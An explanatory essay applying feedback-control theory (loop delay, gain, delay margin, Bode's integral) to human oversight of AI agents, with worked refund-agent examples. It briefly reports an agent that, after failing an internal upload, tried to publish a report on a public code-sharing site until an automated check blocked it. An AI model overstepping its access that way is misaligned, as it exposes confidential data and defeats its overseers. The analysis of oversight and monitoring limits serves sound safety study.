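# Feedback delay and the limits of human correction of fast AI systems

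## Feedback, delay and bandwidth in human oversight of AI

A feedback loop keeps a system near a desired state by observing how far the system has strayed and acting on that observation. Thermostats and cruise control work this way. Much of what people call human oversight of artificial intelligence is also a feedback loop, in which someone watches what an AI system does, judges whether it is acceptable, and steps in if it is not. A well-known weakness of such loops is that a late correction is based on a situation that no longer exists. This hardly matters when the delay is short compared with the pace of the system. As the delay grows, corrections become less effective, then make the system swing back and forth, and eventually do more harm than leaving it alone. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software, can act far faster than people can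 read, so how well people can correct them depends partly on delay.

### A shower with a long pipe

*The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The hot water takes time to travel through the pipe, so the bather feels no change and turns the tap further. When the hot water arrives, it is far too hot. The bather then turns the tap down too far and is soon standing in cold water. Each adjustment is a sensible response to the water on the bather's skin, but it does not account for the water already in the pipe, which the bather cannot feel.

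The same terms describe the shower and any other feedback loop. The shower is the *controlled system*, which is what someone is trying to keep in order (engineers call it the plant). The bather is the *corrector*. The *deviation* is the gap between what the system does and what its overseer wants, measured here in degrees. *Gain* is how strongly the corrector reacts to a deviation of a given size. When the water turns slightly cold, a bather with high gain turns the tap a long way, and one with low gain turns it a little. *Loop delay* is the time from the start of a deviation until a correction takes effect.

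The effect of a delay depends on the gain. In the University of Cambridge's *Process Control*, a laboratory exercise for engineering students, a sensor sits 2.5 metres downstream of a real shower heater, so every measurement comes late. At low gain the temperature approaches its target slowly. Raising the gain gets it there faster up to a point, beyond which the temperature typically swings widely. Budd shows that the product of delay and gain determines whether the water temperature settles, so a bather with a longer pipe can still get a comfortable shower by reacting more gently. Gentler corrections take longer to remove a deviation, which is tolerable only if the deviation is not growing in the meantime.

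The remaining term is *tracking bandwidth*, the fastest fluctuation that a loop still reduces instead of passing on or amplifying. If the boiler cools by a few degrees over half an hour, the bather compensates almost without noticing. If someone in the kitchen opens and closes a tap every few seconds, the bather's adjustment reaches the shower head after the kitchen tap has changed again, and may well make things worse. Chen's *Principles of feedback design*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that a loop shrinks disturbances below its bandwidth and amplifies some of those above it, and that designers can raise the bandwidth only so far. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, a NASA study, also separates the range in which a loop performs well from the wider range in which the hardware allows control at all. The same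 distinction applies to oversight, since having a stop button that works within a second does not mean a person can oversee the system at that speed.

### Delay and the system's own speed

Loop delay is the total time spent noticing a deviation, deciding what to do, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. In the shower, nearly all of the delay is the wait for water to travel through the pipe. The proportions can be quite different in AI oversight. Suppose an agent with access to a customer database starts merging records that belong to different people. An engineer notices an odd number on a dashboard 40 minutes later. The engineer needs ten minutes to work out that this is an error and not a legitimate clean-up, and another five to find a colleague with permission to disable the agent. Jobs already in the queue then run for two more minutes. An off switch that also stopped queued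 jobs immediately would cut the loop delay only from 57 minutes to 55.

Checking at intervals adds to the time it takes to notice a deviation. If someone reads a log once a day, a new deviation goes unseen for twelve hours on average, however alert the reader is.

Whether 57 minutes is a long delay depends on how much the system changes in that time. A ten-second delay can ruin a shower but doesn't matter in a heated swimming pool, whose temperature barely changes in ten seconds. Software faults also differ in how fast they develop. Some deviations are a *steady drift*, which accumulates at a constant rate, so twice the delay means twice the damage. Others grow in proportion to their size, and for these the useful measure is the *doubling time*. With a loop delay of one hour, a deviation that doubles every ten minutes is 64 times its original size when the correction takes effect, while one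 that doubles every six hours has grown by about 12 percent. An operator's promise to respond within an hour therefore means little unless we also know how fast the deviation grows.

The system's speed, in this sense, is how quickly its errors spread, which is different from how many actions it takes per second. An agent that makes a thousand correct edits a minute leaves its overseer nothing to correct, but one that copies a fault into every task it starts may, within a few steps, produce more errors than the overseer can correct.

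### Oversight of AI as a feedback loop

Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that when a machine works through its data faster than people can keep up with, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, explicitly compare oversight to a control loop. In their framework, overseers monitor an AI system at work, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide, and intervene. The intervention changes the work, and the overseers then monitor the result. One example is a tool that flags suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who spots a false alarm overrides it for that patient. Developers who see the tool's accuracy drifting over many patients retrain it. A compliance officer at the hospital can use patient reports to demand retraining. Gaube and colleagues call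 these the real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In terms of delay, they are separate loops around one system, each with its own pace.

The framework also helps explain why noticing problems takes time. Gaube and colleagues write that the signs may be hidden, late or scattered across several systems, and that some appear only in aggregate. For example, no single scan reveals unfair treatment of a group of patients. Overseers have to wait until enough cases have accumulated, and a better dashboard does not shorten that wait. The framework describes who should be in the loop and what they need, but it does not supply a speed limit, which would also require figures for delay and growth.

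Correctors differ in what they can see and what they can do about it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a low-level command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The table lists the main positions. Its last column is a rough judgement, and particular organisations will differ.

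| Corrector | Observes | Means of correction | Likely largest part of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of an agent | A proposed plan or command | Refuse or change it | Deciding |
| Operator or security team | Actions, alerts and logs | Pause the agent, revoke its access, roll back its changes | Noticing |
| Developer | Patterns over many tasks | Retrain or redesign the system | Noticing and taking effect |
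| Regulator or legislature | Incidents, complaints, expert advice | Order changes, pass a law | Deciding and taking effect |

An operator's means of intervening need to be in place before a fault appears. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions among the controls an organisation should set up. If the operator lacks that authority when a fault appears, finding someone who has it adds to the delay.

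Law is the slowest form of correction in the table. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. AI agents came into wide use in the meantime, so the duties will apply to a different kind of system from the one the drafters had in mind. A slow law can still be useful, because once in force it can constrain systems before they act instead of correcting them afterwards.

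### Approval gates and monitoring after the fact

Delayed correction does harm because the system keeps acting in the meantime. An *approval gate* prevents this by making the system wait for a person's consent before it acts. Under *monitoring after the fact*, the system acts at its own speed and a person intervenes later.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw nearly the same line, between a person who is a "gate" and a person who is a "switch". They find it between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. This is a small step on the scale, but it reverses the outcome when the human doesn't respond, because the computer does nothing without approval at a gate but acts once a veto window closes.

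A system can outpace human correction only when people monitor it after the fact. A reviewer who must approve actions before they run may delay the work or let bad actions through, but the agent cannot make a deviation worse with an action that is still awaiting approval. This protection covers only the actions submitted for review. An agent may run hundreds of commands under one approved plan, and if it takes an irreversible action before asking, Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control".

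One machine can combine several kinds of human oversight. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to intervene. Waiting for approval would delay the braking too long, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight.

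Monitoring after the fact also ranges from live observation, where someone may still stop an action under way, to periodic review, which changes only what the system does later. Baum and Laux ask whether a person can step in before an output takes effect, not how much time has passed. If an office holds a batch of decisions until Friday's review, the reviewer can still correct all of them then, but cannot correct a decision that took effect on Monday.

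Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case of periodic review for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read the logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students, and each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they were used to change the assistant, so the team updated it with them only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. In control terms, the tutors were a corrector with hardly any gain, because very little of their feedback reached the assistant.

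Approval gates are becoming rarer as agents take on longer tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, scaled to the risk and reversibility of the action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that approving each decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, while reviewing aggregate performance scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

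Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an example of this change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original default, which was to ask the user before running commands or modifying files. The Decoder reported from an Anthropic study that new users were already letting about 20 percent of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that experienced users gave the agent even more freedom. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on most subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 percent of requests, many probably by reflex, and the change lets the agent work for longer without interruption. A program now checks the agent's actions. The user steps back in after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, if the agent can make no progress,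 and otherwise sees mostly results.

The case for a human gate remains strong where an action cannot be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues for confirmation before high-impact actions, and for software that traces which of the agent's planned steps depend on the held action, so that the others can continue. A gate would then hold up less work, but most of what an agent does would be monitored after the fact, where the ratio of delay to growth matters.

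### Where the comparison is loose

An agent's conduct cannot be measured on a single agreed scale, as a shower's temperature can. Its overseers want it to finish the task, protect confidential information, stay within budget and respect the law, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether it has done so. Results from control theory therefore apply only to a chosen measure, such as the number of corrupted records or of agents that have picked up a fault, and not to misconduct in general. A feedback loop that holds the chosen measure steady can miss all other misconduct.

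The classical results also assume a linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Grauer restricts the aircraft analysis to linear systems with a single input and a single output. AI agents do not behave linearly. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked it. The conduct went from harmless to serious in one step, so a feedback loop that relies on seeing a deviation build up would have given no warning. A gate can help against jumps like this, while monitoring after the fact can only limit the consequences.

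Unlike a falling object, an AI agent can be paused, which stops it from adding to the deviation while people work out what to do. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will always be feasible. An automatic kill switch needs someone to have specified the triggering events in advance, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. A pause also doesn't contain what has already left the agent's control, such as a leaked file or a message that other agents are acting on. As with any other correction, someone must first notice the problem and decide to order the pause.

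So the comparison holds best for a fault that people can measure, that builds up over time, and that an agent can spread before anyone approves it. For such faults, the specific question is which rates of deviation human correctors can keep up with, given the time they need to notice, decide, act and see the action take effect.

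## Theory: why late corrections cause oscillation

In the shower example, the product of gain and delay determined whether the temperature settled. Control theory gives exact limits for that product, and working through a simple loop by hand shows where they come from.

### Correcting from old reports

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests for an online shop. After a software update, it starts approving 100 refunds a day more than the shop's policy allows. Each evening a supervisor tightens the agent's instructions to remove a fraction k of the excess in the latest report, but that report is two days old. If x(n) is the excess on day n, then

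x(n+1) = x(n) − k · x(n−2)

With k = 0.3, the supervisor does nothing on the first two evenings, because the reports still describe the days before the update. The third evening's report shows an excess of 100, so the supervisor removes 30. The next two reports also show 100, and the supervisor removes 30 each time, which brings the true excess down to 10 by day 5. But that evening's report describes day 3, when the excess was 70, so the supervisor removes another 21 and the agent starts refusing refunds it should grant. The overshoot peaks at 26 a day on day 8, and the next swing reaches only about 6.

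A supervisor with k = 0.8 reduces the excess to 20 by day 3. But the reports still show an excess of 100 for two more evenings, so the supervisor keeps tightening the instructions, and by day 6 the agent is wrongly refusing 156 refunds a day. The supervisor then loosens the instructions just as strongly, and by day 10 the agent is approving 215 too many a day.

| Refunds above or below policy | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 12 | Day 15 |
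|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 61 | 40 | 26 | 17 |
| k = 0.3 | 100 | 70 | −11 | −23 | −1 | 6 |
| k = 0.8 | 100 | 20 | −156 | 129 | 109 | −320 |

Levin and May (1976) studied the same equation in *A note on difference-delay equations*, published in a population biology journal. If the reports are d periods old, the deviation dies out only when k is positive and below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

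| Age of the report in periods (d) | k must stay below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Removing exactly the reported deviation (k = 1) is ideal when the report is current, but with a report that is one day old it puts the system at the limit of stability. The excess goes 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and repeats indefinitely, even though the supervisor does the arithmetic correctly every evening.

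### The same loop in continuous time

A corrector who watches all the time and adjusts continuously follows the equation

x′(t) = −k · x(t−τ)

Here the deviation changes at a rate proportional to its size one loop delay (τ) ago. The constant of proportionality, k, is itself a rate, such as 0.3 per day. Haskovec (2020) describes how the outcome depends on the product kτ in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*. Up to 1/e, about 0.37, the deviation shrinks without overshooting. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, it oscillates, but the swings die out. Above π/2, the swings grow.

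The π/2 limit is the smallest value of kτ at which a swing can continue at constant size. Such a swing can be written as x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per unit of time, so one cycle takes 2π/ω. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt), and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωτ), which expands to −k cos(ωτ) cos(ωt) − k sin(ωτ) sin(ωt). The two sides agree at all times only if cos(ωτ) = 0 and k sin(ωτ) = ω. The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2, which gives k = ω and therefore kτ = π/2. With a very small gain the deviation dies out, and as the gain rises, swings must reach constant size before they can grow, so they cannot grow until kτ exceeds π/2.

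At the limit, one cycle lasts exactly four delays, as *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) also notes. The correction is then a quarter of a cycle late, so the corrector pushes hardest just as the deviation passes through zero, creating a new deviation in the opposite direction. If a team's corrections take a week and its error figures rise and fall about once a month, the team has reason to suspect that its corrections are causing the swings.

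A similar substitution gives the limit for overshoot. A deviation that simply decays has the form e^(−rt), and putting this into the equation gives kτ = rτ · e^(−rτ). The right side has a maximum of 1/e, at rτ = 1. If kτ exceeds 1/e, no purely decaying solution exists, and the deviation must oscillate.

Hrabalová and Tomášek's *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method* compares the continuous loop with step-by-step versions and shows that the step-by-step loop has a narrower range of stable gains. When d is large, Levin and May's limit is close to π/(2d+1), which is the continuous limit for a delay of d + ½ periods. Acting once per period therefore has about the same effect as adding half a period to the delay, just as checking a log once a day adds twelve hours on average.

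Real delays vary from case to case. Haskovec cites a result for delays that follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. To avoid overshoot, the product of gain and average delay must then be at most 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a fixed delay. However, the swings always die out, because many corrections arrive early. A team with erratic response times may therefore overshoot more easily than one with a fixed delay but be less likely to lose control altogether.

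### Phase and delay margin

Engineers usually derive the same limits with a different method, which also works for more complicated loops. They break a disturbance into regular waves of different frequencies and ask how late the correction for each wave arrives. *Phase lag* measures this lateness as a fraction of a full cycle, which is 360 degrees or 2π radians. In an example from *Time delays* (Frazzoli, 2010), a wave with a period of 10 seconds arrives 2.5 seconds late, a lag of 90 degrees. The same delay would be a lag of 9 degrees for a wave with a period of 100 seconds and 180 degrees for one with a period of 5 seconds. In general, a delay of τ makes a wave of angular frequency ω lag by ωτ radians, so for a fixed delay the lag grows in proportion to frequency.

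At a total lag of 180 degrees, a correction adds to the deviation instead of subtracting from it. Whether this sustains an oscillation depends on how large the wave is when it returns. In a typical loop, slow waves return larger than they left, fast waves return smaller, and a wave at the *crossover frequency* returns at its original size. The *phase margin* is the additional lag at that frequency that would bring the total to 180 degrees and make the oscillation sustain itself.

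The loop x′(t) = −k · x(t−τ) has its crossover at ω = k. Its corrections change how fast the deviation moves, so their accumulated effect lags by a quarter of a cycle even without any delay. That leaves a margin of 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, and the delay reduces it by kτ radians. The margin is zero when kτ = π/2, the limit found above.

*Delay margin* is the extra delay that a working loop can take before it becomes unstable:

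delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

*Delay and delay margin*, an online course page, analyzes a loop with a phase margin of 100 degrees (1.75 radians) and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second. Dividing the phase margin by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 3.49 seconds, which is how much extra delay the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. With ten times the gain, the crossover frequency rises to 5 radians per second, the phase margin falls to 85 degrees, and the delay margin drops to 0.296 seconds. The higher-gain loop corrects faster but tolerates only about a twelfth as much extra delay.

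The refund supervisor faces the same choice. With k = 0.3, the loop is stable when reports are two days old and would still be stable at four days. If a backlog made the reports five days old, the swings would start to grow, even though neither the agent nor the supervisor had changed.

For this reason engineers usually stay well below the limit. *Time Delays* (Dawson, 2007) takes the same kind of loop, with a delay of about 16 milliseconds, and lowers the crossover to 50 radians per second to leave 45 degrees of margin. This sets kτ at about 0.79, half the stability limit. Dawson's everyday example of a delayed loop is the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. Turning down the volume stops the howl. Moving the microphone away also stops it, despite lengthening the delay, because the sound reaches the microphone more weakly and the gain falls.

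Some loops stay stable under any delay. If a system returns to normal without help and the corrector acts on it only weakly, every wave may come back weaker than it left. The loop then has no crossover and, as *Delay and delay margin* points out, an infinite delay margin. Frazzoli's example is a system that recovers by itself over about a second. Without delay it is stable at any gain, but a one-second delay limits the gain to 2.26. Below a gain of 1, no delay can destabilise it. Deviations that fade by themselves are therefore much easier to oversee than ones that persist until someone removes them, and ones that grow by themselves are the hardest.

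### The fastest fluctuation a loop can reduce

The refund supervisor could do better by recording corrections already made. On the third evening, the supervisor would remove the full 100 and then ignore the next two reports, because they cover days before the correction. The excess would be 100 for three days and zero afterwards. Nobody working from those reports could improve on this, because the first three days are over before a correction can take effect.

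Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, use this kind of ideal corrector to find out how much a delay costs even when everything else is perfect. The ideal corrector cancels every disturbance exactly, but one delay late. What remains is the disturbance minus a delayed copy of itself, which in engineers' notation is 1 − e^(−sτ). For a wave sin(ωt), the remainder is

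sin(ωt) − sin(ωt − ωτ) = 2 sin(ωτ/2) · cos(ωt − ωτ/2)

This is a wave of the same frequency and of size 2 sin(ωτ/2). For slow waves the size is close to zero, because the disturbance has barely changed by the time the correction arrives. The size reaches 1 when ωτ/2 = π/6, which corresponds to a period of six delays. At that point the corrector works continuously without making the disturbance any smaller. If the period is only two delays, the correction arrives half a cycle late and doubles the disturbance.

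Schuster (2025) gives the same crossing point in *Performance Limitations*. Like Skogestad and Postlethwaite, Schuster rounds it to the rule that bandwidth must stay below 1/τ, which corresponds to a period of 6.3 delays. The table applies the exact formula to four loop delays. Its last two columns give the periods at which the ideal corrector removes half and nine-tenths of a fluctuation.

| Loop delay | No reduction at a period of | Half removed at | Nine-tenths removed at |
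|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3 hours | 6 hours | 31 hours |
| One day | 6 days | 12 days | 9 weeks |
| One week | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 14 months |

An overseer with a one-day delay, however skilled, cannot smooth out a fluctuation that comes and goes within a week. To remove most of a fluctuation, the delay has to be about a sixtieth of the fluctuation's period.

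The formula also gives small remainders for some very fast waves. For example, if a wave repeats exactly once per delay, the late correction matches the next cycle. This only works if the disturbance is perfectly regular. Advance knowledge is a more useful exception. Schuster notes that a controller with information about the future can cancel the effect of a delay completely. The six-delay limit therefore applies only to disturbances that nobody predicted. If refund requests surge after every holiday sale, the supervisor can change the instructions beforehand.

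A corrector can also act at frequencies where it doesn't reduce the error. *Limitations for SISO systems*, another course page, measures the bandwidth of an example loop in two ways. The output still moves as much as its target up to about 1 radian per second, but the loop reduces the error only up to 0.036 radians per second. At the higher frequency, the output lags its target by about 200 degrees, so its movements are the right size but come too late. Similarly, a count of interventions per day could make an oversight team look effective even if its interventions came too late to reduce errors.

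### Bode's sensitivity integral

Within its limits, a corrector can choose which fluctuations to reduce most, but it pays for the reduction elsewhere. The *sensitivity* S(ω) is the size of a fluctuation with the loop running, divided by its size without the loop. A value of 0.5 means that the loop halves fluctuations at that frequency, and a value of 2 means that it doubles them. In the 1940s the engineer Hendrik Bode derived a result that, in its modern form for a stable loop around a system that is not itself unstable, gives

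∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity

On a logarithmic scale, halving and doubling are equal and opposite, so every reduction in one range of frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification in another. Skogestad and Postlethwaite compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) sketches a proof. In a stable loop, the logarithm of the sensitivity has no singularities in one half of the complex plane, so by Cauchy's theorem its integral around the edge of that half is zero. The edge consists of the frequency axis and a distant arc. If the loop's response fades fast enough at high frequencies, the arc contributes nothing, so the integral along the frequency axis must also be zero. Frazzoli gives an exception for loops with no delay whose response fades only in inverse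 proportion to frequency, which achieve a net reduction in fluctuations. The loop x′(t) = −k · x(t) is of this kind and reduces fluctuations at every frequency, but the exception no longer applies if there is any delay, however short.

Stein (2003), in the published lecture *Respect the Unstable*, argues that real loops cannot spread the amplification over very high frequencies thinly enough to make it unnoticeable, although this is possible in principle. Every physical loop has a frequency beyond which its timing is no longer reliable, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, and nearly all of the trade between reducing and amplifying fluctuations has to take place below it. If a loop halves every fluctuation in the lower four-fifths of that range, the remaining fifth is only a quarter as wide, so it must offset each halving with four doublings, which amplifies fluctuations by a factor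 of 2⁴, or 16. Stein suggests calling the conserved quantity "dirt", because a control designer, like a ditch digger, can move it but not get rid of it.

In the delayed loop x′(t) = −k · x(t−τ), stronger correction reduces slow fluctuations more but amplifies some faster ones more. A gentle corrector with kτ = 0.37, the highest value that avoids overshoot, leaves 55 percent of an outside fluctuation with a period of 30 delays. A firm corrector with kτ = 0.79, Dawson's setting, leaves 27 percent. At the frequency each handles worst, however, the gentle corrector enlarges a fluctuation by about 40 percent, while the firm one more than doubles it. An organisation that responds to criticism of its slow drift by correcting harder, with the same delay, should therefore expect larger medium-term swings.

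### The price of reacting gently

Gentle corrections keep a slow loop stable, as they did in the shower, but they can make a deviation shrink much more slowly. In the refund example, the supervisor with k = 0.1 never overshoots, but after fifteen days there are still 17 excess refunds a day. In the continuous loop, the fastest decay without overshoot reduces the deviation to about 37 percent of its size over each further period equal to the delay. With a one-week delay, once the first correction has taken effect, a deviation therefore takes about five days to halve.

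Gentle correction also narrows the range of fluctuations that a loop can reduce. The shortest fluctuations it can reduce have a period of six delays for the ideal corrector, just under ten for Dawson's setting, and about fourteen for a corrector that avoids overshoot altogether.

If the deviation grows by c per day and the corrector reacts only to its reported size, the deviation settles at c/k, where k is the gain and correction balances drift. Suppose the refund agent's excess rises by 10 a day and the loop delay is one week. At the highest gain that avoids overshoot, about 0.053 per day, the excess settles at about 190 refunds a day. Halving the delay would permit twice the gain and cut the remaining excess to about 95. A corrector that keeps increasing its correction while any excess remains can remove the excess completely, but this reduces the phase margin.

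Shortening the delay therefore helps more than correcting more strongly. With a shorter delay, the loop can use a higher gain without becoming less stable, and it can reduce fluctuations that would otherwise be too fast to correct.

### How far the linear results carry over

The results above make different assumptions about the corrector. The π/2 limit applies to one that responds in fixed proportion to the latest report and ignores the corrections it has already made. A supervisor who keeps track of pending corrections can make much stronger ones, provided that they have the expected effect. The six-delay limit already allows for such a supervisor, so better record-keeping does not remove it. Bode's integral applies to every linear corrector, however sophisticated.

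All these results assume a linear system. Skogestad and Postlethwaite acknowledge this as an apparent shortcoming of their methods, but report from many case studies that linear measures are often very good guides. They still recommend checking the results with nonlinear simulations. Their experience comes from industrial equipment, for which engineers usually have a tested model, but nobody has a comparable model of a review team and the agents it supervises.

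In the linear model, unstable swings grow forever, but the refund agent cannot wrongly refuse more refunds than customers request. Real swings would grow until they reached a limit like this one, then continue at that size. The linear theory can predict that the swings will start and roughly how long each will last, but not how large they will become.

People are also less consistent than the equations assume. Stein points out that their responses are nonlinear and change over time, and lists reaction time and the inertia of muscles and limbs among their handicaps as controllers. A supervisor alarmed by a growing swing may react more strongly, which raises the gain just when it should fall, while another may recognise the pattern and wait. The exact value π/2 is therefore of little use to a human team, whose gain changes from week to week. The six-delay limit is easier to apply because it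 depends only on the loop delay, which a team can measure.

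## Theory: how fast a deviation can grow and still be contained

The refund agent's excess stayed at 100 a day until someone removed it, so even a slow supervisor could succeed by correcting gently. Gentle correction fails if the excess keeps growing while the supervisor waits. An uncorrected deviation can accumulate at a constant rate, appear all at once, or grow in proportion to its own size. Delay increases the harm from all three, but only growth in proportion to size sets a limit beyond which correction fails altogether.

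### Steady drift and sudden jumps

Suppose the refund excess rises by c per day and a correction takes τ days to work. The excess reaches c·τ before the correction takes effect. If the excess grows by 10 refunds a day each day and the delay is one week, it reaches 70 refunds a day. A supervisor who keeps tightening the instructions can still bring it back to zero. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020), a set of lecture slides, explains why. If a loop of this kind settles, it settles at zero error, because any remaining error would keep changing the correction.

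*Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) shows that a loop can remain stable under any delay if the system merely accumulates what goes into it. With a delay of one year and a low enough gain, the refund loop could be stable, yet the excess would pass 3,600 refunds a day before the first correction took effect. For steady drift, an organisation therefore has to decide how much accumulated damage it can accept.

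The software update that made the agent approve 100 extra refunds a day caused a sudden jump, and even the ideal supervisor could not prevent the first 300. In general, a jump of size J that persists until someone corrects it causes at least J·τ of harm. If the harm happens all at once, as when an agent publishes a confidential file, a later correction can only prevent a repetition. A deviation can also grow after a jump, and the size of the jump may then determine whether anyone can still contain it.

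### Growth in proportion to size

A self-amplifying deviation follows the equation

x′(t) = p · x(t)

where p is the growth rate. Its doubling time is 0.69/p. A fault grows this way if each corrupted record leads an agent to corrupt others, or if each agent with a bad habit passes it on to more agents. Whether faults in AI systems really behave like this is a question for measurement. The theory gives the consequences if they do.

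With a corrector that responds in proportion to the latest report, the equation becomes

x′(t) = p · x(t) − k · x(t−τ)

Without a delay, the deviation shrinks whenever k exceeds p. With a delay, k must still exceed p to outweigh the growth, but also be low enough to avoid growing swings. The range of gains that satisfies both requirements narrows as the delay increases, until no gain does.

The same method as before shows where this happens. Suppose the deviation swings at constant size, as x(t) = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation gives two conditions, k cos(ωτ) = p and k sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing one by the other gives

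pτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ)

An angle between zero and 90 degrees, measured in radians, is smaller than its tangent, so the right side is below 1. The gain can therefore have an upper limit above p only if pτ is also below 1. If pτ is 1 or more, any gain strong enough to outweigh the growth is too strong for the delay. Mirkin reaches the same condition by a different calculation. During a delay of 1/p, which is 1.44 doubling times, an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of 2.7.

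The table shows how the range of workable gains narrows for a deviation that doubles every hour.

| Loop delay | k must exceed | k must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | p | 13 p |
| 30 minutes | p | 3.9 p |
| 60 minutes | p | 1.7 p |
| 80 minutes | p | 1.1 p |
| 87 minutes or more | p | no gain works |

With a ten-minute delay, a team can badly misjudge how strongly to respond and still contain the fault. At 80 minutes, a response that is slightly too weak lets the fault grow, and one that is slightly too strong causes growing swings. A real team would lose control at delays well below the 87-minute limit, because nobody can judge the growth rate of a new fault to within a few percent.

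### The limit for every linear corrector

A corrector can do better by also watching how fast the deviation is changing, which helps it estimate what has happened since the report. How much better was unknown until Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, answered a question from a published collection of open problems in control theory. They considered every linear time-invariant corrector, meaning one that computes corrections from observations by a fixed linear rule. The rule can be arbitrarily complex and can use the whole history of the loop.

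They proved that if a deviation grows at rate p, no such corrector can keep the loop stable for every delay from zero to a maximum above 2/p. A delay of 2/p is 2.9 doubling times, in which an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of 7.4. For a fault that doubles every hour, the limit is 2 hours and 53 minutes.

Mirkin gives a compact proof. A pure delay leaves the size of every wave unchanged and only makes it arrive later. In engineers' notation, the factor (α − s)/(α + s) does the same, and its lag increases as α falls. The proof puts this factor into the loop in place of the delay and follows what happens as α falls:

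1. When α is infinite, the factor adds no lag, and a working corrector keeps the loop stable.
2. When α has fallen to p, the factor exactly cancels the mathematical term that represents the growth. The corrector has then lost its hold on the growth, and the loop is unstable whatever the corrector does.
3. Somewhere between these values, the loop must reach the edge of stability, where a wave of some frequency ω continues at constant size.
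4. A real delay that makes this wave equally late has the same effect. That delay is (2/ω) · arctan(ω/α), which is always less than 2/α. Since α is still above p at this point, the delay is also less than 2/p.

In lecture slides for a control course, Johansson uses a related shortcut, treating a delay of τ as a factor of this kind with α = 2/τ. Setting α equal to p gives τ = 2/p.

The bound is tight when the system has one growing mode and no other feature that makes it hard to control. Middleton and Miller construct correctors that tolerate delays arbitrarily close to 2/p, but warn that these are not practical designs. In Mirkin's version, the corrector responds to both the size and the rate of change of the deviation, with a gain barely above the growth rate. This loop tolerates a long delay but controls very little. Its crossover frequency approaches zero, and a small error in the gain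 can make it unstable.

Middleton and Miller show that the tolerable delay is shorter if the system at first responds to a correction in the wrong direction. Pausing an agent might have this effect if its backlog causes errors elsewhere before the pause does any good. When the initial wrong response is nearly as slow as the deviation's growth, the tolerable delay approaches zero. For a deviation that oscillates on its own without growing, the limit is one full cycle. With two or more deviations growing at different rates, the fastest gives an upper limit of 2/p. Middleton and Miller suspected that the true limit is generally lower, but could neither prove nor disprove it. A team facing several faults at once may therefore have less than the full 2.9 doubling times of the fastest one.

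### What engineers accept in practice

Designers of real systems stay much further from the limit. Åström requires pτ to be below 0.33, which allows a delay of about half the doubling time. *Loop Shaping*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives 2 as the absolute limit but uses 0.3 as the condition for robust control.

| Limit | Largest pτ | Doubling times | Growth during the delay | Longest delay if the deviation doubles every hour |
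|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åström's rule of thumb | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.4-fold | 29 minutes |
| Proportional correction | 1 | 1.44 | 2.7-fold | 87 minutes |
| Every fixed linear corrector, if it must also work at all shorter delays | 2 | 2.9 | 7.4-fold | 2 hours 53 minutes |

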